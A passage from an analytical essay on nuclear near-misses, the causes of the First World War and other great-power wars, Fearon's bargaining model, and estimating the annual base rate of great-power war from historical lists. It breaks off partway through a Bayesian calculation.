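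On the night of 27 October, exhausted batteries forced B-59 to surface among American warships. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch, shining searchlights and firing cannon past the boat. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, B-59's captain, Savitsky, thought war had started. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called him back and calmed him. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

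The evidence for this version is also thin. Ketov was not on B-59, and the crew members who supported his account did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his 1997 talk he mentioned no nuclear order, no vote and no role of his own in preventing a launch. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain so badly that he could not give orders, and that when he could see again, the aircraft were clearly firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov also said the captain might have instinctively dived after the first shots and believed he was at war. Arkhipov had a motive to play the incident down, since he thought press reports about it were meant to defame the Soviet military. There is fairly good evidence that a captain could easily have mistaken harassment for war. It is much less clear that B-59's captain ordered a nuclear launch, and neither the archive's reconstruction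 nor Arkhipov's talk supports the story of a vote.

Leaders had little influence over what happened. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the navy's signalling charges, and his brother Robert recalled him asking whether they could avoid having "our first exchange with a Russian submarine". They did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear weapon, and the Americans around the submarine did not realize that its captain might be close to using the weapon.

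### The false alarm and the war scare of 1983

On 26 September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were again very tense, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre outside Moscow, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Radar operators could not confirm a launch, and five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike. Petrov later called his decision a "50–50" guess. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

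Petrov could not have started a nuclear war himself, although popular accounts credit him with preventing one. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to act on a warning that the radars did not support. He certainly spared them that decision, which they might have had only minutes to make.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland responded with an unusual alert, and one Soviet commander ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. US Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots chose not to respond with an American alert. *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, published by The Conversation, reports the view of Nate Jones, who has published many of the declassified documents. He argues that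 the Kremlin's fear was genuine and that only Perroots's decision avoided further escalation. The National Security Archive (2013) showed that the exercise was less routine than sceptics had claimed. Its new elements included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles draws on archives across the former Soviet bloc to argue instead that senior leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. Many accounts attribute the alarm to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles found that it was still in early development. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by the time of the exercise, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not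 willing to start a war".

That remark is weak evidence of Andropov's mood in November 1983 because it came more than two years before the exercise, and some of the relevant Soviet records are still secret. The evidence that Soviet forces really went on alert is much stronger than the weak evidence of panic in the Kremlin. The forces could have been on alert without such panic, because commanders can prepare for a war that their leaders do not expect. An American alert in response could have made those preparations seem justified, whatever Andropov believed.

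### The choice after the accident

Pauly and McDermott argue that someone still has to choose nuclear war after an accident. Who makes that choice depends on the situation. After a collision or a mechanical failure, the leader does. In a panic, leaders may be unable to control themselves, and in a false alarm they choose on the basis of a mistake. If they have delegated authority, a subordinate may choose instead, and in a limited war the enemy may.

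Schelling looked for chance in events outside the threatener's control, but Pauly and McDermott argue that the leader can be its source, even if every missile is under perfect control. Emotion can also strengthen deterrence, because an attacker has to consider that the victim may want revenge even when retaliating would gain it nothing.

Psychological experiments suggest that anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. Both emotions were present in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. When Kennedy first heard about the missiles he said, "He can't do that to me", and Khrushchev reacted to news of the blockade by shouting contradictory orders. By the end, in Katzenstein's account, both men dreaded war, and this dread pushed them towards a settlement. The crisis therefore supports the theory that emotion matters, but it also shows a weakness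 in it, because predicting how emotional leaders will act requires knowing which emotion will prevail.

Pretending to lose self-control is less effective. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to believe that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, an approach he called the "madman theory". He sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace. A North Vietnamese official later said the bluff failed because American troops were visibly leaving, so Nixon's "big stick" was shrinking. The operation still risked an accident, because two of the bombers flew unsafely close to each other.

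In the debate published by Hymans and colleagues, the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells agrees that the theory should include human choice but notes that choice can reduce the danger as well as increase it. If leaders can decline to escalate after an accident, accidents are less likely to lead to war than Schelling's account implies. But anger and the desire for revenge add new routes to war. She also stresses that a threat works only if its target believes one of these routes could lead to war, regardless of the threatener's actual state of mind.

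Her main criticism is that Pauly and McDermott rely too heavily on Schelling's image of two climbers roped together. Climbers do not usually start as enemies, so the image cannot explain how two states become hostile or what keeps them that way. She also doubts that limited nuclear war counts as brinkmanship, because she thinks coercion has failed by the time a state uses a nuclear weapon. That state has shown that it does not expect all-out retaliation, so its opponent has little left to threaten it with.

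Pauly and McDermott concede that they may have "tied our hands" by arguing on Schelling's abstract terms, though they think the abstraction helps explain his lasting influence. They agree that credibility depends on what the target believes, but still count limited war as a form of brinkmanship. They also accept that the theory needs better tests and, because there are only about twenty nuclear crises to study, propose experiments, interviews and analyses of war games. Landau-Wells cites a set of seven experiments in which people who could respond reflexively tended to escalate when they felt another player had wronged them. However, those people were playing a game, without advisers to restrain them or cities at risk.

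Preventing accidents is not enough if the danger lies in decisions. Pauly and McDermott recommend that governments prevent any leader from ordering a nuclear launch alone, give up plans to launch as soon as they receive a warning, maintain hotlines, and check orders repeatedly. They add that extra time helps only if people use it to question a decision, since a frightened or angry leader can become more certain of a mistaken decision over the course of an hour.

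## Accident and miscalculation in the outbreak of great-power wars

The nuclear crises of 1962 and 1983 ended peacefully, so they cannot show how a war between great powers begins. People usually look to 1914 for that, and often conclude that such wars start by mistake, which can mean either accident or miscalculation. In an accidental war, no leader decides to fight, but a clash or a military timetable leads to fighting anyway. Miscalculation involves a deliberate choice by leaders who misjudge its consequences. A hotline or a lock on a weapon may prevent an accident, but it does little to stop a government that starts a confrontation because it expects its rival to back down.

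### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austrian leaders blamed Serbia and decided to crush it, and in early July Germany promised them unconditional support, known as the blank cheque. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a humiliating ultimatum on 23 July. Two days later Russia, Serbia's protector, secretly began preparing to mobilize. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next day. Russia then mobilized part of its army against Austria-Hungary, and on 30 July ordered general mobilization, against Germany as well. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and within days France and Britain were also fighting.

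In the best-known account of the outbreak of the First World War, Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), the leaders lost control. Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". President Kennedy had read the book before the Cuban missile crisis.

Germany's war plan is the main reason to believe this. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and their Schlieffen Plan relied on Russia being slow to prepare, so that most of the German army could defeat France before turning east. Once Russia began preparing for war, every day that Germany waited left it less time to defeat France. On 28 July 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was getting worse "from day to day". Russian generals wanted to get as far as they could with their preparations before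 Germany noticed. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) blamed a wider European faith in attack for making the crisis uncontrollable.

In a 1990–91 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the loss-of-control account had remarkably little basis in fact. Hymans and colleagues quote his conclusion: "There had been no 'loss of control,' only an abdication of control." He thought the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could have kept seeking a settlement after Russia's general mobilization but chose to let events take their course.

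The Russian decisions fit this argument well. On 29 July the Tsar replaced general mobilization with a partial one, so he was able to stop general mobilization when he wanted to. Two days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told the French and British ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only against Austria-Hungary. Zagare notes in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (2009) that when the Tsar approved general mobilization after all, officials in St Petersburg generally understood that it would probably mean war with Germany. They had also kept their earlier preparations secret, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, finds the same awareness in all five major European powers that went to war.

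Trachtenberg later called the opposing argument "largely correct" in an essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). On this argument, German leaders refused to compromise for weeks because they thought Russia was bluffing. When Bethmann learned of Russia's partial mobilization, he reversed his policy, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had just warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, and had offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. A settlement seemed possible, but Russia's general mobilization left no time for one.

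But Trachtenberg adds that the negotiations cannot be separated from the military moves. Bethmann became interested in a settlement only because Russia's preparations had convinced him that war was a real danger, but the same preparations made his generals more impatient to act. Trachtenberg thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently if Russia had mobilized more slowly, or if Britain and Germany had begun looking for a compromise sooner.

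The political scientists Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated Trachtenberg's interpretation with him in the same journal in 1991. Levy had asked a different question about the crisis, namely whether the war came from the leaders' interests and constraints or from their poor handling of events. In a later summary of his article, he wrote that war was already likely when the archduke died, and that the leaders had only a little room for manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. If he is right, the decisions of the last few days were deliberate but mattered less than Trachtenberg's account implies, because few good options remained.

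Levy's conclusion depends on his view that Austria-Hungary and Germany both preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. Zagare doubts this, at least for Germany, because it would mean that Bethmann's frantic appeal to Vienna was insincere.

Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the 2017 forum, goes further than Levy. He argues that German leaders preferred a continental war even to a small victorious war against Serbia, because they expected Russia to become too strong to beat. On this reading, the war did not result from a mistake about Russia. Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, largely agrees. Trachtenberg counters that French leaders had similar attitudes. The deputy head of the French army wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation,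 which would deprive France of a victory he was sure of. Copeland replies that French leaders thought this way only because they correctly believed that Germany was bent on war.

Zagare shows that the First World War can be explained without assuming that Germany wanted it. In his game-theoretic model, a challenger can reasonably make a demand if it thinks the defender will probably concede, as Russia had done in 1909 after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. Austrian and German leaders expected Russia to stand aside again, but it did not. He concludes that the war was in a sense unintended, but not at all accidental.

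This debate may never end; *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, published by 1914-1918-online, describes a century in which every consensus has proved fragile. But most of the present disagreement is about what Germany wanted and whose decisions mattered most, and neither side's argument depends on the claim that nobody chose the war. On Trachtenberg's and Zagare's evidence, the outbreak of war in 1914 looks like a miscalculation that the military plans left too little time to correct.

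### Whether any war has started by accident

The First World War is the standard example of an accidental war, and if it was not one, there may be no others. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, argues that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war even though modern research traces the First World War to deliberate choices. He examines what the lack of accidental wars means for those theories. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, makes the slightly weaker claim that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorization, are rare, and that leaders often hold back after an incident. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel, but neither event started a full-scale war. Israel and Iran went to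 war in June 2025 because Israel decided to attack.

Accidental wars are so rare partly because of how people define war. A border clash counts as a war only if the fighting continues, and troops rarely go on fighting for weeks unless their leaders let them. By the time a thousand soldiers have died, someone in each capital has almost certainly decided to let the fighting continue. An unauthorized nuclear launch would be different, since it could kill far more people than that in half an hour. The history of conventional war is therefore good evidence that a stray shot does not force two governments into a long war, but much weaker evidence about nuclear accidents.

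### Fearon's bargaining model

Miscalculation is harder to explain than it first appears. War costs both sides lives and money, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to the terms it would eventually produce. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that many familiar explanations ignore this point. They explain why a government might find war attractive, but not why it could fail to find a settlement that both sides preferred to war.

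In his model, states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it otherwise. The war costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, in the same units as the territory. A can therefore expect p − cA from a war, and will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − cB, which means it would rather let A have any share up to p + cB than fight. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

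p − cA and p + cB.

Suppose A's probability of winning, p, is 0.5 and war would cost each side 0.1. Both sides would then prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60 percent of the territory to fighting. The width of this bargaining range equals the combined cost of the war, cA + cB, so a range exists whenever war is costly. Even a state that is certain to lose has some bargaining power because, as Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, the winner would still bear the cost of fighting. If A were sure to win at a cost of 0.1, it would accept 90 percent of the territory without a fight, and B might keep the other 10 percent.

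The result holds only if the states can divide the territory or compensate each other in some other way, and if they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. They must also be able to trust each other to keep the bargain, and a state may not be able to trust a rival that is growing stronger. Even when all these conditions hold, the states may not see the bargaining range if they disagree about who would win.

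Suppose A believes its chance of winning, p, is 0.7, while B believes it is 0.4. The costs are still 0.1 each. A expects 0.7 − 0.1 from a war, so it demands at least 0.6. B expects to lose 0.4 + 0.1 by fighting, so it yields at most 0.5. No division satisfies both, so they fight. At least one estimate must be wrong, and a settlement better for both must have existed.

In general, the demands clash when the gap between the two sides' estimates is greater than the combined losses they expect from war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side expected to lose 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would accept 0.5 and B would yield up to 0.6, so they could settle despite the same disagreement. Two governments that both expect to win with small losses are therefore especially likely to fight. If both expect a nuclear war, the expected losses are so large that no disagreement about who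 would win could rule out a settlement. Slantchev concedes that, for the same reason, very destructive wars are somewhat hard to explain with the model.

How well this fits 1914 depends on what the leaders expected. The sociologist Michael Mann, writing in New Left Review in 2024, argues that most of them were confident of winning and wrongly believed the war would be short. But in the 2017 forum, Trachtenberg cites the historian Stig Förster, who found that Germany's military leaders understood what such a war would be like and accepted it anyway.

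### Why the errors survive

If a government discovers that its rival expects to do well in a war, it should consider what the rival might know. Fearon relies here on a game-theory result that two perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. A lasting disagreement between rational governments must therefore come from private information, such as knowledge of their own weapons, plans or willingness to suffer. Since they could avoid the war by sharing this information, an explanation of the war must also show why they don't share it.

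Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, Japan had good reasons to keep quiet about its military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, as were most European observers. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100 percent. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their army had improved over the previous decade. They had repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, which Russia refused because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Praising their own army would not have changed this belief, because the Russians had no reason to trust such claims. Proof would have been more persuasive, but it might have revealed the plans on which Japan's chances depended.

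A government that is unsure of its rival's resolve faces the same difficulty. Suppose A will demand less if B says it is ready to fight. A resolute B will say so, but so will a bluffing B, because B loses nothing by saying it. A therefore learns nothing from the statement and makes the demand it would have made anyway.

German leaders treated Russian warnings this way in 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but a bluffing minister would have said the same thing, and it did little to change minds in Berlin.

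Bethmann also concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria-Hungary and avoided asking the British directly what they would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why Grey did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

A government can show that it isn't bluffing by taking steps that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. These signals can reveal resolve, but many work only because they create a real danger of war, as Russia's partial mobilization did. A government whose safer warnings are ignored may therefore have to accept a greater risk of war to be believed.

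War can follow even if neither side has misjudged the odds. Suppose A and B agree that each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1 of what is at stake. B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. If A demands 0.6, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if its cost is 0.4. Otherwise they will fight, and war is worth 0.4 to A. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.65, which is better than the certain 0.6, so A makes it and accepts a 50 percent risk of war.

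Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) describes Bethmann's policy in 1914 as a similar gamble. Bethmann backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia, and accepted some risk of a continental war in the hope of splitting Russia from its allies. If such a gamble fails, people will naturally say that the government misjudged its rival, though it may have judged the risk correctly and been unlucky. Erik Gartzke took this idea further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon. He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly random and so cannot be fully explained.

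### Misperception and overconfidence

Real leaders misread the information they have, unlike the governments in Fearon's model, which reason perfectly from limited information. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. They also assume that others can see their peaceful intentions, so they take a rival's alarm as a sign of hostility. In a 1983 article, Levy distinguished misjudging an adversary's capabilities from misjudging its intentions, and added that leaders can make the same errors about third parties. A government may start a war it cannot win because it underestimates its enemy's strength, or fight an unnecessary one because it exaggerates its enemy's hostility.

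The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon notes that the claim sounds like a theory of rational miscalculation, but that Blainey attributed the disagreement to moods, nationalism and leaders who surround themselves with people who agree with them. Sharing information, which would help a rational government, might therefore not help an overconfident one.

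Mann offers broad historical evidence of overconfidence. He writes that most European rulers who started wars between 1400 and 1940 were defeated. The later emperors of China's Song dynasty began six offensive wars and won one. In nineteenth-century Latin America, the states that started wars lost six and won two, and all eight leaders responsible fell from power. Mann makes an exception for attacks on much weaker opponents, which often succeeded.

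These counts are suggestive, but they mix very different periods, and the most relevant count is open to dispute. Singer and Small found that states that started wars after 1815 had won more often than they lost. A defeat also does not prove that the loser was overconfident. A state that expects to lose will often concede before any fighting, so the wars that occur tend to be those whose outcome was hard to predict. A leader who attacks with a 40 percent chance of winning, because conceding seems worse, will usually lose without having misjudged anything.

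Predictions made before a war are better evidence, which is why the estimates of 1904 are useful. The records of 1914 are less clear, because French generals were confident of winning while many German leaders thought even an immediate war would be a considerable gamble.

### Korea, autumn 1950

After China entered the Korean War, American and Chinese armies fought each other directly, whether or not the conflict counts as a war between great powers. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950. By the end of September, American-led United Nations forces had driven the invaders back to the old border at the 38th parallel. President Harry Truman's government then had to decide whether to stop there or unify Korea by force.

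Chinese leaders tried to influence that decision. The United States did not recognize the new communist government in Beijing, so Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, sent a warning through India. In the early hours of 3 October, he called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. The message reached Washington within hours, but American officials thought Panikkar too friendly to Beijing to be reliable. Truman suspected that China was trying to intimidate the United Nations, which was about to vote on Korea's future. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought the warning was probably a bluff.

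American troops crossed the parallel a few days later. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, told Truman that the Chinese were very unlikely to intervene and would suffer a great slaughter if they tried. Chinese troops began crossing the border in large numbers four days later.

Fearon's argument explains much of this error. China had an obvious interest in saving North Korea without fighting, so its leaders would have issued the same warning if they had been bluffing, and Washington could dismiss it. A large, visible movement of troops might have been more convincing, but it would also have exposed them to American bombing and given up surprise. The Chinese army instead moved at night and hid during the day.

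Private information does not explain what happened next, though. Chinese troops attacked South Korean forces in late October and inflicted heavy losses on an American regiment at the beginning of November, then withdrew into the hills. The Americans now had direct evidence that China was willing to fight, but MacArthur's headquarters still put the number of Chinese soldiers in Korea at no more than about 70,000, when there were around 300,000. On 24 November MacArthur began an offensive that he hoped would end the war. The Chinese struck back the next day, and by early January they had taken Seoul.

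Overconfidence is the better explanation at this stage. MacArthur and his staff took the Chinese withdrawal as a sign of weakness, which fitted what they already believed. Mann writes that ideology led American, Chinese and North Korean rulers all to underestimate their enemies, and the later course of the war supports him. Chinese leaders pushed past the 38th parallel, hoping to drive the Americans out of Korea. Their armies suffered very heavy losses in the spring of 1951, and the front settled close to where the war had begun.

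The war between China and the United States in Korea began with decisions by both leaders rather than an accident. Truman authorized the advance across the 38th parallel, and Mao Zedong ordered the intervention. The Americans miscalculated, but reading Zhou Enlai's warning correctly would have prevented the fighting only if Truman had then halted at the parallel and Mao had been content with that. Historians who have worked with Chinese sources disagree about whether Mao would have been, and some think he was leaning towards intervention well before the Americans crossed.

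### Japan, 1941

Fearon mentions a common explanation that Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 because its leaders misjudged American willingness to fight a long war for control of the South Pacific. Japanese leaders knew that the American economy was far larger than their own, but they hoped that enough early victories would persuade Washington to settle. Mann adds that they trusted martial spirit to overcome the odds.

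Japan's leaders misjudged American resolve in 1941, but it is less clear that this error caused the war. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese leaders found the conditions for restoring it, which included withdrawing from China, intolerable. Some of them might have chosen war even with a more accurate view of their chances.

American leaders hardly stumbled into war either. Trachtenberg quotes the diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who wrote on 25 November 1941 that President Franklin Roosevelt was asking how to manoeuvre Japan into firing the first shot "without allowing too much danger to ourselves". Washington expected a Japanese attack but badly misjudged where it would fall and how much damage it would do.

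### The trouble with hindsight

A bad result does not show that leaders miscalculated when they went to war. The loser would usually have done better to concede at the start, and when a war ruins both sides, as the First World War did, everyone seems to have been wrong. Judged by results, nearly all wars start by mistake. Japan's leaders took a fifty-fifty gamble when they attacked Russia, and they happened to win in 1905. If they had lost, historians would probably list the attack among the great miscalculations.

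In his introduction to the 2017 forum, Jervis notes that the outcome of a war also affects how people judge the leaders who began it. Few people agonize over who was responsible for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, partly because Prussia won it quickly. After a catastrophe, people judge the leaders incompetent, either for wrongly expecting to win or for going ahead when they expected disaster.

A fairer way to judge whether miscalculation caused a war is to set aside who won and examine what leaders believed at the time, whether they should have known better from the evidence they had, and whether more accurate beliefs would have changed their decisions. Russia in 1904 probably meets this test, since its leaders did not want an Asian war and refused to compromise only because they thought Japan would not attack. Germany in 1914 meets it if Zagare is right about what its leaders wanted, but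 not if Copeland is right. The United States clearly misread China in 1950, though better judgement might not have prevented the fighting. Japan in 1941 is the weakest of the four cases for miscalculation.

Great-power wars therefore do not usually start by accident. It is plausible that they usually start through miscalculation, but a few famous cases cannot prove it, and leaders also misjudge each other in crises that end peacefully. In 1962 Khrushchev wrongly thought he could place missiles in Cuba without provoking a dangerous confrontation, and Kennedy's advisers did not know about the battlefield nuclear weapons there. To show that such errors cause wars, historians would have to find that they were more common or more serious before wars than in crises that ended peacefully.

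## Counting great-power wars and estimating a base rate

The outbreaks of 1914, 1941 and 1950 help explain why great powers fight. To estimate how often they do, researchers usually start from a base rate, the number of past wars divided by the number of years on record. In *Great power war*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, the great-power conflict researcher Stephen Clare wrote that there had been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, or about 2 percent a year. The rate depends on the counting method, and a different method gives one seven times as high.

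### Levy's list

Jack Levy compiled one of the few lists of wars that go back 500 years, and Goldstein reprints it in *Data Analysis 3*. It contains 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 in which at least one great power fought. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them, or about 13 per century.

Many of the 64 wars were small. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) includes any war that killed at least 1,000 people across all participants. Levy counts the Ottoman Empire as a great power until 1699, and fifteen of the 64 wars were against it. Goldstein repeated some of his analysis without those wars because he considered the Ottomans outside the early European system. Levy also divides the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 into four wars. Leaving out the Ottoman wars and counting the Thirty Years' War once would reduce the total from 64 to 46.

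Even 46 is far more than two a century. Clare took the figure of two a century from Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*, which cites Levy and Goldstein for it, but it roughly fits only the wars that were unusually deadly for their time. Goldstein found that battle deaths in great-power wars peaked roughly every fifty years, with ten peaks between 1495 and 1945. The wars at those peaks include the last phase of the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars.

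The starting date matters as much as the threshold. On Levy's list, 26 great-power wars began in the sixteenth century, 17 in the seventeenth, 10 in the eighteenth, 5 in the nineteenth and 5 between 1900 and 1975. Great-power wars were therefore becoming rarer long before nuclear weapons existed, but they were also becoming deadlier. Goldstein puts usual battle deaths at around ten thousand a year in the sixteenth century and about two million a year in the world wars. He suggested that another era may have begun around 1945, in which great-power wars would be even rarer, shorter and more severe.

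Levy counts China as a great power from 1949, which makes the Korean War a great-power war. About 955,000 great-power soldiers died in battle, and only six wars on the list killed more. The war was large enough to count, so anyone who leaves it out has to argue that China was not yet a great power. Even that argument is not enough under Reiter's coding, which counts the Soviet Union as a participant too.

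The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 raises the same problem. Levy excludes it from the great-power wars because he dates Japan's status from 1905, the year it won. The Correlates of War project dates Japan's status from 1895 and includes the war. A state often proves that it is a great power by successfully fighting another, so a list that dates its status from the victory will omit that war.

### How surprising the peace since 1945 is

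Suppose a great-power war has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, regardless of what happened the year before. The chance of none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is then 0.98⁸¹, or about 19 percent. If the Korean War counts as a great-power war, there has been one in that period, compared with an expected average of 1.6. The chance of one or none is about 52 percent, so this record would not be surprising at a 2 percent annual rate.

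The calculation with Korea is inconsistent, though. Its rate is based on the few wars that stood out in their time, but it counts Korea because great powers fought on both sides. By that standard, the smaller wars between great powers before 1945 should count too, which would raise the rate. One possible defense of the mixture is that Korea killed about five times as many great-power soldiers as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–1871, which is one of Goldstein's ten peaks. But nobody has a rule that picks out those ten wars and also makes clear whether Korea belongs with them.

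The table compares the two-a-century rate with rates from lists that apply one rule throughout. The Correlates of War figures come from the ten wars that Siverson and Ward list, nine of them before Korea. For the three lists, the calculation assumes that wars arrive at random at a steady rate. If the average number of wars in 81 years is x, the chance of none is e⁻ˣ and the chance of one or none is (1 + x)e⁻ˣ.

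| Basis for the rate | Great-power wars up to 1945 | Average for 81 years | Chance of none | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a century | not a full count | 1.6 | 19% | 52% |
| Levy's list from 1495 | 63 in 451 years | 11.3 | 0.001% | 0.015% |
| Levy's list from 1816 | 8 in 130 years | 5.0 | 0.7% | 4% |
| Correlates of War from 1816 | 9 in 130 years | 5.6 | 0.4% | 2% |

All three lists include Korea, so the last column applies to them. A period as peaceful as the one since 1945 would be unlikely but not astonishing on the lists that start in 1816, and close to impossible on Levy's full list. Siverson and Ward quote a calculation Levy reported in 1991, based on the previous five centuries, that put the probability of no war among the leading states between 1945 and 1989 at about 0.005. That calculation treats the period as free of great-power war, although Levy's own list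 includes Korea.

These numbers are good evidence that great-power wars have not continued at the rate of the sixteenth century. They are much weaker evidence that something changed in 1945, because the rate had already been falling. They also depend on the assumption that one war does not make the next more likely, which is doubtful for the two world wars. Researchers can get more data by testing all interstate wars, but most of those involve at most one great power.

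A cruder method ignores everything before 1945. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen on the next trial as

(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. With no great-power war in 81 years, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent for the next year. With one, it gives 2/83, or about 2.4 percent. The dispute over China's status in 1950 therefore doubles the estimate. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the same method gives a 47 percent chance of at least one war if Korea does not count and 73 percent if it does. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The rule starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and nobody believes that about great-power war.

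### Earlier long intervals

Levy's list has no great-power war between the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the start of the Crimean War in 1853, a gap of 38 years. It has a second gap, of 43 years, between 1871 and 1914, although the Correlates of War list breaks this one with the Russo-Japanese War. The present interval is longer than either, at 73 years since the Korean armistice of 1953, or 81 years since 1945 if Korea does not count. Still, the peace that ended in 1914 was also the longest on record at the time.

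Siverson and Ward argued in 2002 that the peace before 1914 was more remarkable than the one after 1945. They counted the pairs of great powers that could have fought each other, since peace is less surprising when fewer wars are possible. There were 19.9 such pairs on average from 1871 to 1913, but only 11.8 from 1947 to 2000.

This argument has weakened with time. Their list has had seven great powers since 1991, which makes 21 pairs. If the list has stayed the same, the period since 1947 now contains about 1,180 pair-years (one for each pair of powers in each year), up from about 640 in 2000. The period 1871–1913 contains about 860.

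Siverson and Ward also compared how long pairs of great powers were at war. They found 78 months of war between 1816 and 1913 and 99 months between 1947 and 1989. The earlier period had more than twice as many pair-years (one pair of great powers for one year), so there was about three times as much great-power war per pair-year during the Cold War as in the century before 1914. All 99 months come from the Korean War, which is counted three times because China fought the United States, Britain and France. The result also depends on ending the earlier period just before the First World War.

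Counting pairs assumes that Britain and the United States are as likely to fight as China and the United States. Of the 21 pairs today, ten are between the United States and its allies or among those allies. Siverson and Ward anticipated a similar objection and answered it with the case of Britain and France, which did not fight a war with each other between 1816 and 1940. The two countries had two arms races, and around 1860 Britain built many coastal fortresses because its government feared a French invasion, even though they look like friends in hindsight. This is a good answer for the nineteenth century, but it is less convincing for allies that have spent more than seventy years planning to fight on the same side.

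Counting wars by size avoids having to decide which states are great powers. Coulson (2022), in *On (the Likelihood of) War*, used a catalogue of conflicts since 1400 and found eight that caused more than a million casualties, or one every 44 years on average. The rate is again about two a century, but the wars are different and include Nigeria's civil war of 1967–1970. Coulson expected the next such war by 2053 if Nigeria's is included in the data, and by 2031 if it is not. Neither date is reliable, because Coulson defines the expected wait as running from the present but adds it to the year in which the last such war began.

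### Clare's Bayesian estimate

Clare's own forecast weighs two hypotheses about the period after 1945: that the risk of great-power war has stayed at 2 percent a year, or that a more durable peace has cut it by 80 percent, to 0.4 percent. Before taking the quiet years into account, he gave constant risk a 65 percent probability and durable peace 35 percent. He then updated these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis made the evidence more likely.

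The evidence was 77 years without a great-power war, from 1945 to 2022. Under constant risk, the chance of this is 0.98⁷⁷, or 21 percent. Under durable peace it is 0.996⁷⁷, or 73 percent. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives

constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137
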